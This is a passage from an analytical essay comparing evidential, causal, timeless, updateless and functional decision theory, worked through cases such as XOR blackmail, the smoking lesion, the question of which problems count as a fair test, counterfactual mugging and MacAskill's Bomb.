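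The philosopher Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, has a case that contains neither a predictor nor a twin. An agent is sure that the past determines everything she does. She must take one of two bets on the claim that the past was such as to make her take bet B:

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Take bet A | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Take bet B | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

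A follower of CDT takes bet A, because it is $9 better in either column and she can't affect the past. But taking it makes certain that the claim is false, so she loses $1. A follower of EDT takes bet B and wins $1. A causal decision theorist can say, as Lewis did about the million, that the $10 was never available to her. But nobody here is rewarding irrationality, and she could tell before betting that bet A would lose.

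EDT can also save its followers the cost of committing themselves in advance. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe a Newcomb problem in which the agent can first pay $300,000 for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. If the predictor has not yet made a prediction, a follower of CDT signs. A follower of EDT knows that she will take one box anyway, so she keeps the $300,000.

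Everitt and colleagues think that problems of this kind are common, because employers predict whether their staff are trustworthy and parents predict what their children will do. If the stakes are high, CDT and EDT disagree even when such forecasts are only slightly better than chance. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, agrees that a modestly accurate predictor could exist today by relying on statistical patterns among people, but he thinks that once we picture such a predictor concretely, we should plainly take both boxes.

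Neal also offers a causal explanation of why one-boxing is attractive when the predictor is almost perfect. He argues that the predictor could be so accurate only by simulating the agent's thoughts. If a simulated mind is conscious, the agent can't tell whether she is the person or the simulation, and if she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box. CDT then recommends one-boxing too. This explanation requires a contested view of consciousness, and it doesn't cover Ahmed's bets, which involve no simulation.

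### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells answered the charge that EDT forbids smoking with the tickle defence. It is named after an imaginary agent who feels a tickle in her little finger whenever the predictor has filled the box. Once she knows whether she feels the tickle, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box. Eells thought that an agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires could make her choice uninformative in the same way.

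In Khan's formal argument, C is the lesion, A is the act of smoking, S is the cancer, and T is a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires.

1. The lesion can influence what she does only through her beliefs and desires. Given T, it makes no further difference to whether she smokes: P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not C).
2. She knows what she believes and wants, so P(T) = 1. It follows that P(A | C) = P(A | not C).
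3. Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so her smoking is no evidence about the lesion: P(C | A) = P(C | not A).
4. Smoking is related to cancer only through the lesion, so it is no evidence about cancer either: P(S | A & T) = P(S | T).

Suppose the agent notices that she loves smoking and concludes that there is a 90% chance she has the lesion. Her chance of avoiding cancer is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 10.8%. She knows this before she decides, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Smoking is worth $108,000 + $1,000 and abstaining $108,000, so a follower of EDT smokes.

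*Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) gives a formal model in which a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and the desire is correlated with smoking. EDT recommends not smoking in this model. An evidentialist can accept the calculation but reply that it applies only to an agent who has to infer her desire from her own behaviour.

Yudkowsky and Soares largely concede the point. They call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and say that EDT can handle it with a tickle defence and "rightfully claim abuse". The problem's statistics would not hold among followers of EDT, who would all abstain, or among followers of CDT, who would all smoke. Their paper still lists "more utility than EDT on the smoking lesion problem" among FDT's achievements.

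The first step of this defence can fail, because a lesion might influence how someone reasons as well as what she wants. Eells assumed that an agent would consider this influence negligible compared with everything else that had made her rational, such as her training. That assumption is reasonable for an ordinary lesion, but it isn't a necessary truth.

#### Whether the defence proves too much

A more serious worry for evidentialists is that the same argument may lead them to take both boxes. If an agent's knowledge of her own mind removes the correlation between smoking and cancer, it may also remove the correlation between one-boxing and getting the million. Eells welcomed this result because he wanted EDT to agree with CDT.

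Soares and Fallenstein judged in 2015 that attempts to repair EDT by letting the agent reconsider partway through deliberation had mostly failed. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) offers a model in which one such attempt succeeds. The model builds on earlier work by Skyrms, in which an agent gradually becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently looks better according to EDT. As she deliberates, she learns about her own inclinations, and the correlation between her act and the contents of the box weakens.

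If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxing is initially worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so she becomes more inclined to take one box. The two acts become equally good when one-boxing raises the probability of the million by only a tenth of a percentage point. In Skyrms's model, her deliberation can stop at that point, when she is almost sure that she will take one box. Huttegger argues that a thorough agent has no reason to stop deliberating just because her options are tied. If she continues, the correlation weakens further, she starts to favour two-boxing, and she ends up certain to take both boxes.

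A follower of EDT who deliberates like this will usually get $1,000, so she answers the objection about smoking but loses EDT's best result. Khan found another drawback in Death in Damascus, a problem in which Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will be in tomorrow. In Khan's version, survival is worth 10 to her and fleeing to the other city reduces her payoff by 1. An ordinary follower of EDT stays, since Death will probably find her either way and staying avoids that loss. If she instead deliberates as Huttegger describes, her choice can depend on exactly how the correlation fades.

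An evidentialist who wants to smoke and also to take one box needs a reason to treat the cases differently. A plausible reason is that the lesion works through a craving the agent can feel before she starts to reason, whereas a good predictor forecasts the conclusion of her reasoning, which she can't know until she reaches it. Neal defines Newcomb's problem so that nothing the agent knows, including how her deliberation is going, should change her probability that the forecast matches her act. If she is about to take one box and considers switching, she has to allow that the predictor foresaw the switch. On these terms EDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking, the combination that was supposed to set FDT apart.

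### The cosmic ray problem

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a simpler case in place of the lesion. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her and reverse her choice, in which case she will have to spend $1,000 on a hospital check-up. Suppose she is almost certain that she will take the $1. If she took the $100, the most likely explanation would be a cosmic ray, and she would expect to end up $900 poorer. Under EDT, she should therefore take the $1. Her prediction is then correct, so nothing she sees will give her a reason to revise it.

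If the chance of a ray is one in a million and she gives herself even a 1% chance of deliberately choosing the $100, taking it is only weak evidence of a ray. The expected hospital bill is then about ten cents, so she takes the $100. She turns it down only if her probability of deliberately choosing it is below about nine in a million, and no one is likely to start with such a belief about so easy a choice.

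This makes the case remote, but it doesn't remove the objection. Nothing in EDT forbids such a belief, and the agent's choice shouldn't depend on it. Followers of CDT and FDT take the $100 whatever they expect themselves to do. A follower of EDT who gives an act a probability of zero can't even evaluate it, because probabilities conditional on that act are undefined. Everitt and colleagues therefore require their agents to give every act a probability above zero.

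The reconciliation of EDT with CDT also fails here. Huttegger finds that the two can still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective, as does someone who fears that a ray will reverse her choice. A better repair is to condition on what she *decides* instead of on what her hand does. A ray that reverses her choice after she has made it is no more likely if she decides on the $100 than if she decides on the $1. Deciding on the $100 is then worth almost $100, provided she initially gives that decision some probability. This brings EDT closer to FDT, in which the agent also evaluates the output of her reasoning and not her bodily movement.

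### XOR blackmail

Neither self-knowledge nor a more careful description of the act helps with XOR blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein introduced it as a story about a stock-trading program that gives a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is always honest and never wrong finds out whether the rumour is true. He then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these holds:

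- she has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter;
- she has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

("XOR" is the logician's name for "exactly one of the two".) The letter explains this rule. Should she pay?

A follower of EDT conditions on having received the letter. If she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000. If she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. So she pays, even if she knows herself perfectly and was already certain that she would pay and that her house was therefore sound. A follower of CDT refuses because paying doesn't kill termites. A follower of FDT refuses because her decision affects whether she gets a letter, but not whether she has termites.

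Let p be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. People who would pay get the letter only when they have no termites, and people who would refuse get it only when they do. The expected losses are:

Policy of paying: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

Policy of refusing: p × $1,000,000

Paying costs (1 − p) × $1,000 more than refusing, on average. Suppose p is 10%, and compare a thousand people who would pay with a thousand who would refuse. In each group, a hundred have termites. The other nine hundred payers each get a letter and send $1,000, so the payers lose $900,000 more in total than the refusers.

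An evidentialist can correctly point out that, among people who receive the letter, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each. But the predictor chose who would receive it. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem similarly compare only people whose boxes have the same contents, and one-boxers tell them to look at the whole group. It is awkward for a one-boxer to reject that kind of comparison there and rely on it here.

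She has a better response, which is to apply EDT to policies using her prior, without updating on the letter. The predictor did nothing to the house, so the probability of termites is p given either policy, and she refuses to pay. She needs no causal diagram or theory of logical dependence.

### Where the newer theories' gains come from

This could be called policy-level EDT. It lets us separate two changes that TDT, UDT and FDT often combine, one in when the agent evaluates her options and the other in what she allows to vary with them.

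Everitt and colleagues show that even the question of timing contains two steps: evaluating whole policies instead of single acts, and judging those policies by the agent's prior. They define two versions of EDT for an agent who acts and observes repeatedly. In action-evidential decision theory, she treats only her next act as evidence. In policy-evidential decision theory, she treats everything she would do from now on as evidence, including what she would do in situations that never arise. In both versions she still updates on what she has already observed, so she would take both boxes if she could see inside them. To one-box in that case, she would have to judge whole policies by her prior.

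Everitt and colleagues prove that, for CDT, it makes no difference whether the agent intervenes on her next act or on her whole future policy, because an intervention gives no evidence about anything causally upstream of it.

The table shows each combination of the two changes. Each cell gives the choice in the original Newcomb problem, in Parfit's hitchhiker after the agent reaches the city, and in XOR blackmail after the letter arrives.

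| | Only effects vary with the choice | Everything correlated with the choice varies | Whatever depends on the agent's computation varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act, after updating** | CDT: takes both boxes, doesn't pay the driver, refuses the letter | EDT: takes one box, doesn't pay the driver, pays the letter | TDT: takes one box, doesn't pay the driver; the letter depends on how she updates |
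| **Policy, by the prior** | Policy-level CDT: takes both boxes, doesn't pay the driver, refuses the letter | Policy-level EDT: takes one box, pays the driver, refuses the letter | FDT applied to policies: takes one box, pays the driver, refuses the letter |

A follower of TDT will refuse to pay if she keeps her updated probability of termites fixed when she sets the node, but she will pay if she instead holds the letter fixed and lets that probability adjust. The entry for policy-level CDT assumes that the forecast and the driver's judgement are already in the past, so it is too late to precommit.

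Dai left open how to interpret P(o | π) in UDT1.1. The theory belongs in the middle column if P(o | π) is an ordinary conditional probability, and in the right-hand column if the "mathematical intuition" behind it reflects only what follows logically from the policy.

Ordinary EDT already achieves the gains over CDT in Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma, which come from letting the forecast or the twin's choice vary with the agent's own. The gains over EDT in Parfit's hitchhiker, the transparent Newcomb problem and XOR blackmail come from judging policies by the prior, which an evidentialist can also do. An evidentialist who accepts the tickle defence can also get the extra $1,000 that CDT's followers get in the smoking lesion problem. None of these results requires logical dependence, the most distinctive and least finished part of FDT.

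### Where policy-level EDT and FDT still differ

Policy-level EDT and FDT give different recommendations when an agent's policy is correlated with something that neither causes nor models it. Suppose a gene causes cancer and also affects how people reason about smoking, so that the tickle defence doesn't apply. Half the population has the gene, and 90% of them adopt a policy of smoking, compared with 10% of the other half. As in the original problem, 99% of people with the gene get cancer, compared with 1% of those without it.

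A follower of policy-level EDT treats her policy as evidence about the gene. Her chance of avoiding cancer is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 89.2% if she abstains and 10.8% if she smokes. Abstaining is worth $892,000 and smoking $109,000, so she abstains. A follower of FDT assigns the gene a probability of one half either way, since the gene doesn't depend on what her decision function returns. For her, smoking is worth $501,000 and abstaining $500,000, so she smokes.

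The proof that no policy beats the one UDT selects can't settle this disagreement, because in this case a policy's expected value under the prior depends on whether the agent conditions on the policy or intervenes on it.

Everitt and colleagues describe a related case in which treating more of a policy as evidence seems to make an agent choose worse. A parasite makes people fond of cats and eventually ill. The agent may meet a kitten, and she can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. A policy-evidential agent reflects at the outset that she wouldn't stroke a kitten if she met one, takes this as a sign that she is healthy, and doesn't see the doctor. An action-evidential agent updates on not stroking a kitten only if she meets one, so she goes to the doctor.

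An evidentialist can reply that these correlations have to hold among people who reason as the agent does, not just in the population at large. If she knows that she chose her policy by working through the sums above, what matters is how often people who did the same have the gene. Once she takes that into account, her choice may give her no further evidence about the gene, and she can smoke. But if the correlation persists among such people, policy-level EDT still recommends abstaining. To justify smoking in that case, a follower of FDT has to show that the gene is merely correlated with the agent's reasoning, while a predictor's forecast depends on that reasoning.

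## Which problems count as a fair test

Advocates of FDT claim that it does at least as well as its rivals on fair problems. The restriction is needed because no theory does at least as well as its rivals on every problem. Suppose one theory recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and another recommends two-boxing. A mind reader gives $1,000,000 to everyone who would take one box if they faced the problem, so followers of the first theory get a million and followers of the second get nothing. A different mind reader pays everyone who would take both boxes, and the results are reversed. Neither theory does at least as well as the other in both cases. One can construct such cases for any two theories that disagree about a problem.

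Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such games provide little evidence about which theory is better for making decisions. Followers of CDT would do badly in a game that punishes everyone who takes the $100 in the cosmic ray problem, but that is no reason to turn down the $100.

### What the restriction rules out

A fair problem requires the agent to have accurate beliefs, which rules out the case of the agent who trusts a predictor that is really tossing a coin. The outcome must also depend only on behaviour in the problem at hand, which rules out both mind readers, who pay people for what they would do in some other problem. The same requirement rules out MacAskill's world where people who follow FDT are burned at the stake, because the punishment depends on the theory people follow and not on what they do.

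"Behaviour" has to include what the agent would do in situations she never reaches. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver leaves a follower of CDT in the desert because she would not pay once she reached the city. If only her actual acts counted, the problem would be unfair and FDT would lose its best example. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by Schwarz, quotes a version of the paper that explicitly counts counterfactual behaviour as well.

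In problems where the outcome depends only on what the agent physically does, no theory beats CDT. If the outcome also depends on predictions of what she will do in the situation she is in, CDT can lose and TDT does better. If it depends on what she would do in other situations as well, TDT can lose and UDT does better. Each of these classes of problems includes the one before it, and UDT does well in all of them, which is a point in its favour. But if we widen the class again to include problems where the outcome depends on the agent's theory, no theory does best. Advocates of the newer theories therefore need a reason to exclude those problems while counting the earlier classes as fair.

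Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent may be unable to choose her decision procedure but can choose the act it produces, so it is unfair to punish her for the procedure and fair to punish her for a predicted act. A causal decision theorist can reply that she cannot affect the prediction either, once the predictor has made it. The distinction is also less sharp for a deterministic agent, whose procedure and circumstances already settle what she will do.

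### Acting differently from a copy

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet state the restriction precisely. They imagine that someone has a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Suppose there are two buttons, left and right, and the copy presses left. Carl, who follows CDT, escapes punishment if he presses right. Fiona can't escape, because her copy always presses the same button she does. Yet the same rule applies to everyone, and it refers only to which button they press.

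Yudkowsky and Soares find this game intuitively unfair to Fiona. They would compare her result with Carl's result in a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of Carl. But they don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether one always exists.

Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. Suppose someone simulates a follower of TDT choosing one of ten numbered boxes, and puts $1,000,000 in the box she is least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered of these if there is a tie. A follower of TDT can do no better than choose each box with a probability of one-tenth. The money then goes into box 1, and she wins $100,000 on average. A follower of CDT can work this out, take box 1 and win the million. With a thousand boxes, the TDT follower's average falls to $1,000.

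*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) gives a method for building a troublesome case for any decision theory, even if its supporters claim only that it is unbeaten on fair problems. If a theory merely permits the winning choice, following it doesn't ensure that choice. Adding a special rule for the troublesome case creates a new theory, and the same method works against that one. If problems of this kind are fair, no theory is unbeaten, including FDT and CDT.

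### A predictor who simulates someone else

In a slightly modified version of Newcomb's problem, followers of CDT get more money than followers of TDT. As before, the transparent box holds $1,000. Before the agent arrives, the predictor simulates a follower of TDT facing this problem. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box, and nothing if it takes both. She does this no matter who the real agent is, and everyone knows it.

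A follower of TDT reasons as she does in the original problem. Her choice and the simulated agent's are outputs of the same computation, so she takes only the opaque box, expecting $1,000,000 rather than the $1,000 she expects from taking both. A follower of CDT works out that the simulated agent took one box, so the opaque box must be full. She takes both and gets $1,001,000. A follower of EDT does the same, because her own choice gives her no new evidence about what a follower of TDT would do. If the transparent box held $999,000 instead of $1,000, the followers of CDT and EDT would each get almost twice as much as the follower of TDT.

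An advocate of TDT can object that the predictor has singled out one theory, but she treats its followers no worse than anyone else. She never examines the person who chooses, and everyone finds $1,000,000 in the opaque box. The case therefore passes Wells's equal-opportunity test, while Newcomb's original problem fails it. Anyone who still calls the case unfair has to argue that the TDT follower's link to the simulation is itself a disadvantage.

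The predictor could also divide her attention equally. Suppose she tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a follower of CDT or a follower of TDT. The CDT follower takes both boxes, so heads leaves the opaque box empty. The TDT follower takes one, so tails leaves it full. Real followers of TDT take one box and average $500,000. If they took both, the simulated TDT follower would too, and they would get only $1,000. Real followers of CDT take both and average:

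0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

They still come out $1,000 ahead, although the predictor is as likely to simulate their theory as the other one.

The remedy from the footnote gives a very different result. It compares a TDT follower whose predictor simulates TDT with a CDT follower whose predictor simulates CDT. The TDT follower gets $1,000,000 and the CDT follower gets $1,000. But this is Newcomb's problem again, because each predictor has worked out what the agent's own theory recommends. A causal decision theorist will repeat that the CDT follower got less because the predictor offered her less.

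Another reply is that the story is inconsistent. If the predictor always tells the truth, she can't tell the simulated agent that she has already run a simulation unless there was an earlier one, and one before that, and so on. If she says "either I have simulated you or you are the simulation", even a follower of CDT who resembles the simulated agent might have a causal reason to take one box. But the predictor can work out on paper what TDT recommends and fill the box accordingly, without running a simulation.

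A follower of TDT might also look for some difference between herself and the simulated agent. If the simulated agent's program contains the label "Ann" and hers contains "Beth", perhaps she can take both boxes and get the extra $1,000 without supposing that Ann would do the same. But if such a trivial difference makes their decisions independent, two followers of TDT with different labels will defect against each other in a prisoner's dilemma. Whether it does depends on the account of subjunctive dependence, which is unfinished.

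### Two followers of TDT and one of CDT

The next case doesn't need a predictor. A group contains two followers of TDT and one follower of CDT. Someone draws two of the three at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Neither player knows which of the other two she faces, but both know the group's makeup. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, she gets 5 and the other gets 0.

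A follower of TDT has an even chance of meeting the other follower of TDT, who will do whatever she does, and an even chance of meeting the follower of CDT, who will defect. Her expected payoffs are:

Cooperate: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5

Defect: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

She cooperates. The follower of CDT defects against an opponent who is certain to cooperate, and gets 5.

The same thing happens in a large population. If a share p of the population follows TDT and the rest follow CDT, a follower of TDT expects 3p by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she cooperates when p is more than a third. A follower of CDT then expects 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, which is 1 + p more than a follower of TDT expects. When 90% of people follow TDT, they average 2.7 and followers of CDT average 4.6. When p is less than a third, everyone defects and gets 1. Followers of CDT never do worse than followers of TDT in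 this game, and often do better. In Topper's simulation, followers of FDT did well because they could usually recognise one another, which nobody can do here.

One explanation is that an agent does better by belonging to a small group when a larger group is cooperating. On this view, the CDT follower's success has little to do with her theory. But a lone TDT follower playing with two CDT followers gains nothing, because all three defect and get 1.

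Followers of UDT also would not exploit being in a minority by chance. Suppose everyone follows UDT, and a lottery puts 1% of them in red rooms and the rest in blue ones. Those in red rooms could defect against the cooperating majority. But this policy is bad when judged by the prior, because a defector and a cooperator get 5 between them, while two cooperators get 6. So they all cooperate, whatever their room. They would defect only if they treated their own room colour as known from the start.

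The game also counts against the claim that followers of the newer theories would have no reason to change. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, FDT is "reflectively stable in fair problems". Suppose an agent must design the third player, and the other two players follow TDT and can't change, but will see her design. If she submits a follower of TDT, all three cooperate and her player gets 3. If she submits a follower of CDT, the other two still cooperate and her player gets 5. Even if she follows TDT herself, she should submit a follower of CDT.

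An advocate can say that this problem isn't fair, because the other players' choices depend on how the third player decides. The other players might also defect whenever someone submits a CDT follower, to discourage such designs. Whether that threat could work depends on who commits first. If they simply cooperate, they treat both designs the same. Defecting then has different results for the two designs only because the other players' choices are linked to a TDT follower's choice and not to a CDT follower's.

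If we exclude this game, we also have to exclude many situations where only some people reason as the agent does. The newer theories were meant to explain how agents can cooperate in groups, and real groups are usually mixed. Dai, who discusses the case, is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he suggests that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the FDT paper, may have been wrong to present the theory as a clear advance. He thinks academic philosophers might have been more interested if the institute had presented this work as showing that decision theory is harder than anyone had realised.

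### Procreation

Schwarz's counterexample in *On Functional Decision Theory* concerns a man deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended having no children, his father would probably have had none and he would not exist, so FDT tells him to have a child. A CDT follower with the same father has no child, and his life is much better.

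Schwarz gives no numbers, but the argument works only if the man's choice is linked closely enough to his father's. Suppose never existing is worth 0, a miserable life 10 and a good life 100. Let q be the probability that the father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommends having a child, the man gets 10. If it recommends having none, he gets 100 × (1 − q), because he exists only if his father's choice was different. FDT therefore recommends having a child when q is more than 90%. At 95%, for example, having a child is worth 10 and having none is worth 5.

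Some readers object that the story is impossible. If the father faced exactly the same choice, he also had reason to believe that *his* father did, and so on back forever. Schwarz answers that the man only has reason to believe this about his father. A 95% belief can meet the requirement that beliefs be accurate without an endless line of fathers. Suppose twenty generations of men all have the same evidence and can't tell which generation they belong to. The first man's father faced a different choice, but the fathers of the other nineteen, or 95%, faced the same one.

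An advocate of FDT can also use these numbers to defend it. If all twenty men follow FDT, they all have miserable lives, worth 200 in total. If they all follow CDT, the first man has a good life worth 100 and the other nineteen never exist. CDT therefore averages 5 over the twenty possible people but 100 over the people who exist, while FDT averages 10 on both counts. Schwarz says he can't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT's followers do better here. The average over possible people is one, but it counts someone who is never born as having done badly.

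Another objection is that the comparison gives the two sons different problems, because only the FDT follower's choice is linked to his father's. If each son instead has a father who follows the son's own theory, the FDT follower exists but is miserable, and the CDT follower probably doesn't exist. As with the simulation, matching the problems reverses the result. If both fathers followed CDT and faced the same choice, neither son would exist, so the FDT follower would do no better than the CDT follower.

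Schwarz and a commenter on his post worked out a simpler example for readers who distrust examples about never existing. A woman pays Fred $20 for walking her dog. She then asks for $9 back and convinces him that, before paying, she worked out what FDT would recommend he do. If FDT had recommended keeping the money, she would have paid him only $10. She didn't consider which theory Fred follows. If he follows FDT, he returns the $9 and has $11, because he compares this with the $10 he would have had if FDT recommended keeping the money. If he follows CDT, he keeps all $20.

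In each of these cases, followers of CDT benefit from choices that a newer theory recommends. The simulated agent leaves $1,000 behind, the two followers of TDT cooperate, and the father accepts a miserable life. A theory of rational choice for self-interested agents gives no grounds for objecting to free-riding as such, though an advocate may call this free-riding. The claim was that followers of FDT never end up with less.

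### Whether fairness can be defined without taking sides

A natural way to exclude these cases is to call a problem fair if each policy has the same expected value for every agent, whatever theory she follows. The table applies this test, using FDT's account of what would happen if an agent chose differently. For the prisoner's dilemma, it gives the third player's payoffs when the other two players follow TDT. For Procreation, it assumes that the father follows FDT in 95% of cases and faced a different choice in the other 5%.

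| Problem | Choice | Value to a follower of the newer theory | Value to a follower of CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| | Both boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Predictor simulates TDT | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| | Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Prisoner's dilemma among three | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| | Defect | 1 | 5 |
| Procreation | Have a child | 10 | 10 |
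| | Have no child | 5 | 100 |

Newcomb's problem passes and the other three fail. The game with Fiona's copy also fails, because pressing right is safe for Carl but not for her. This definition looks like the one Yudkowsky and Soares were missing, but it has two drawbacks.

One objection is that this definition of fairness makes the claim that UDT does best on fair problems close to trivial, because UDT picks the policy with the highest value by construction. The definition gives a causal decision theorist no independent reason to rank policies this way.

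The other drawback is that to fill in the table we must decide what would happen if an agent chose differently, and the theories disagree about that. According to CDT, a follower of TDT who took both boxes in the simulation problem would get $1,001,000, because the box is already full. Each choice then has the same value for everyone, so the problem is fair. In Newcomb's problem, CDT also holds the contents fixed, so taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 to someone whose box is full and $1,000 to someone whose box is empty. Followers of different theories usually find different contents in the box, so by CDT's reckoning Newcomb's problem is not fair. The same definition can therefore class a problem as fair or unfair, depending on which theory we use to apply it. We can't settle the matter by observation, because no follower of TDT takes both boxes in the simulation problem.

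Schwarz makes this objection more generally. He asks what it means for an outcome to "depend only on" the agent's behaviour. If it means evidential dependence, he says, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means causal dependence, causal decision theorists will say that the outcome in Newcomb's problem also depends on the contents of the box, which the agent can't control. He can roughly see a reading on which FDT's followers do better in many fair problems, though not all, but he considers that reading tailored to FDT. He concludes that there is no "non-question-begging criterion" by which FDT always wins.

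The objection shows that fairness isn't a neutral standard for comparing the theories. It doesn't show that FDT is wrong about which problems are fair, and a follower of CDT who calls Newcomb's problem unfair relies just as much on her own theory. If she judges fairness only by whether everyone finds the same boxes, she can count the simulation problem as a win for CDT. But then she must also accept the ten-box game as fair, and someone could design a version of that game aimed at CDT.

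### How often such problems arise

An advocate of FDT could give up the claim that it never loses and argue instead that it earns more on average. With the original prizes, a follower of FDT gets $979,000 more than a follower of CDT in Newcomb's problem, and $1,000 less when the predictor simulates FDT whoever is choosing. She earns more overall if she faces the second case fewer than 979 times for each time she faces Newcomb's problem. Few people would work out one theory's advice and then use it to reward everybody, so this case barely weakens the claim about averages. Groups that mix linked and unlinked members are much easier to find.

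*One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* questions whether fair problems matter most. It points out that the universe is often unfair, and that real predictors are much more likely to be imperfect than perfect. The usual puzzles assume that a predictor is equally accurate about everyone. A real predictor will probably find some ways of reasoning easier to predict than others, and might prefer to deal with predictable agents.

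Suppose the opaque box may hold $2,000 and the transparent one holds $1,000. The predictor finds followers of FDT hard to read. She fills the box for 60% of them if they would take one box and for 5% if they would take both. She also mistakes 20% of CDT followers for one-boxers. The averages are:

Follower of FDT, one box: 0.6 × $2,000 = $1,200

Follower of FDT, both boxes: 0.05 × $2,000 + $1,000 = $1,100

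Follower of CDT, both boxes: 0.2 × $2,000 + $1,000 = $1,400

FDT's followers make the best choice available to them and still end up with $200 less than CDT's followers. This problem isn't fair, because the results depend on how easily the predictor can read each theory's followers. But an employer who judges applicants by their manner may well misread some kinds of people more often than others. Such differences in accuracy would hardly matter with Newcomb's original prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, but they matter more when the prizes are closer in size.

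Yudkowsky and Soares hold that problems like Newcomb's are common, because people constantly make agreements and resist threats while trying to predict one another. Schwarz thinks that Newcomb's problem itself practically never arises. Both claims could be true, since everyday predictions are usually far less accurate than Newcomb's predictor, and people often respond to reputation or the chance of meeting again, which CDT also takes into account. Neither Schwarz nor Yudkowsky and Soares estimate how often each kind of problem occurs, and without those estimates nobody can say which theory has the higher average payoff.

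## Accepting a loss in full view for the sake of a better policy

An agent who judges policies by the prior sometimes has to choose an act that she knows will leave her worse off. In Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent Newcomb problem, her willingness to take the loss has already benefited her, since without it she would probably be dead in the desert or looking at an empty box. Critics object most strongly to her choice in cases where her policy has brought her nothing and never will.

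### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines a predictor who is always honest and never wrong. The predictor tells an agent that he has tossed a fair coin and that it landed tails, and he asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, provided he predicted that she would pay on tails. She had not heard of the offer before, she will not meet him again, and paying has no other effects. By the prior, the two policies are worth:

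Policy of paying: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

Policy of refusing: $0

With these amounts, paying is the better policy if the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time.

But the agent knows that the coin landed tails, so she loses $100 if she pays and nothing if she refuses. Among a hundred people who would pay, about fifty win $10,000 and fifty lose $100, for a total gain of about $495,000. A hundred people who would refuse gain nothing, but each still does better than the payers who saw tails.

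A follower of CDT refuses to pay, because paying can't make the coin have landed heads. A follower of EDT also refuses. Paying would be evidence that the predictor would have rewarded her on heads, but that evidence is worth nothing to her once she knows the coin landed tails. A follower of TDT treats the prediction as depending on her computation, as she does in Newcomb's problem. But she first updates on tails, which rules out the only outcome in which a favourable prediction earns her anything, so she refuses too. Followers of UDT, updateless FDT and policy-level EDT still give heads a probability of one half after seeing tails, so they pay.

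One of Nesov's readers suggested a more ordinary version. A lottery has two tickets left at $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. The agent is out, so her friend Bob buys one for her. It loses, and he asks her for the $100. Many people would pay him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But the agent will see Bob again, and she may feel she owes him. A follower of CDT can count both as reasons to pay, so the story gives little support to paying a stranger she will never meet again.

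In another variant, the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if she would have paid on the other result. An agent who would pay on both results always gains $9,900, and one who would always refuse gains nothing. A follower of EDT can pay here even after updating on how the coin landed, if she takes her paying on heads as evidence that she would have paid on tails. So the variant doesn't prove that she should care about the result that didn't come up, and it is a stronger argument against CDT than against updating.

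### Bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case with higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but she will burn slowly to death if it contains a bomb. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to find out which box she would take, and put a bomb in Left if and only if he predicted she would take Right. He makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion (10^24) cases. He left a note saying that he predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe, she has a happy life, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

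Followers of CDT and EDT take Right. To see what FDT recommends, let D be the amount in dollars that would be as bad for her as burning to death. Suppose that the predictor worked out what she would do on reading this note. By the prior, the expected costs are:

Policy of taking Left: D ÷ 10^24

Policy of taking Right: about $100

Taking Left is cheaper unless D is more than $10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion dollars), so FDT recommends Left to anyone who values her life at less than that. But an agent who has read the note knows that Left will burn her to death and that Right will cost her $100.

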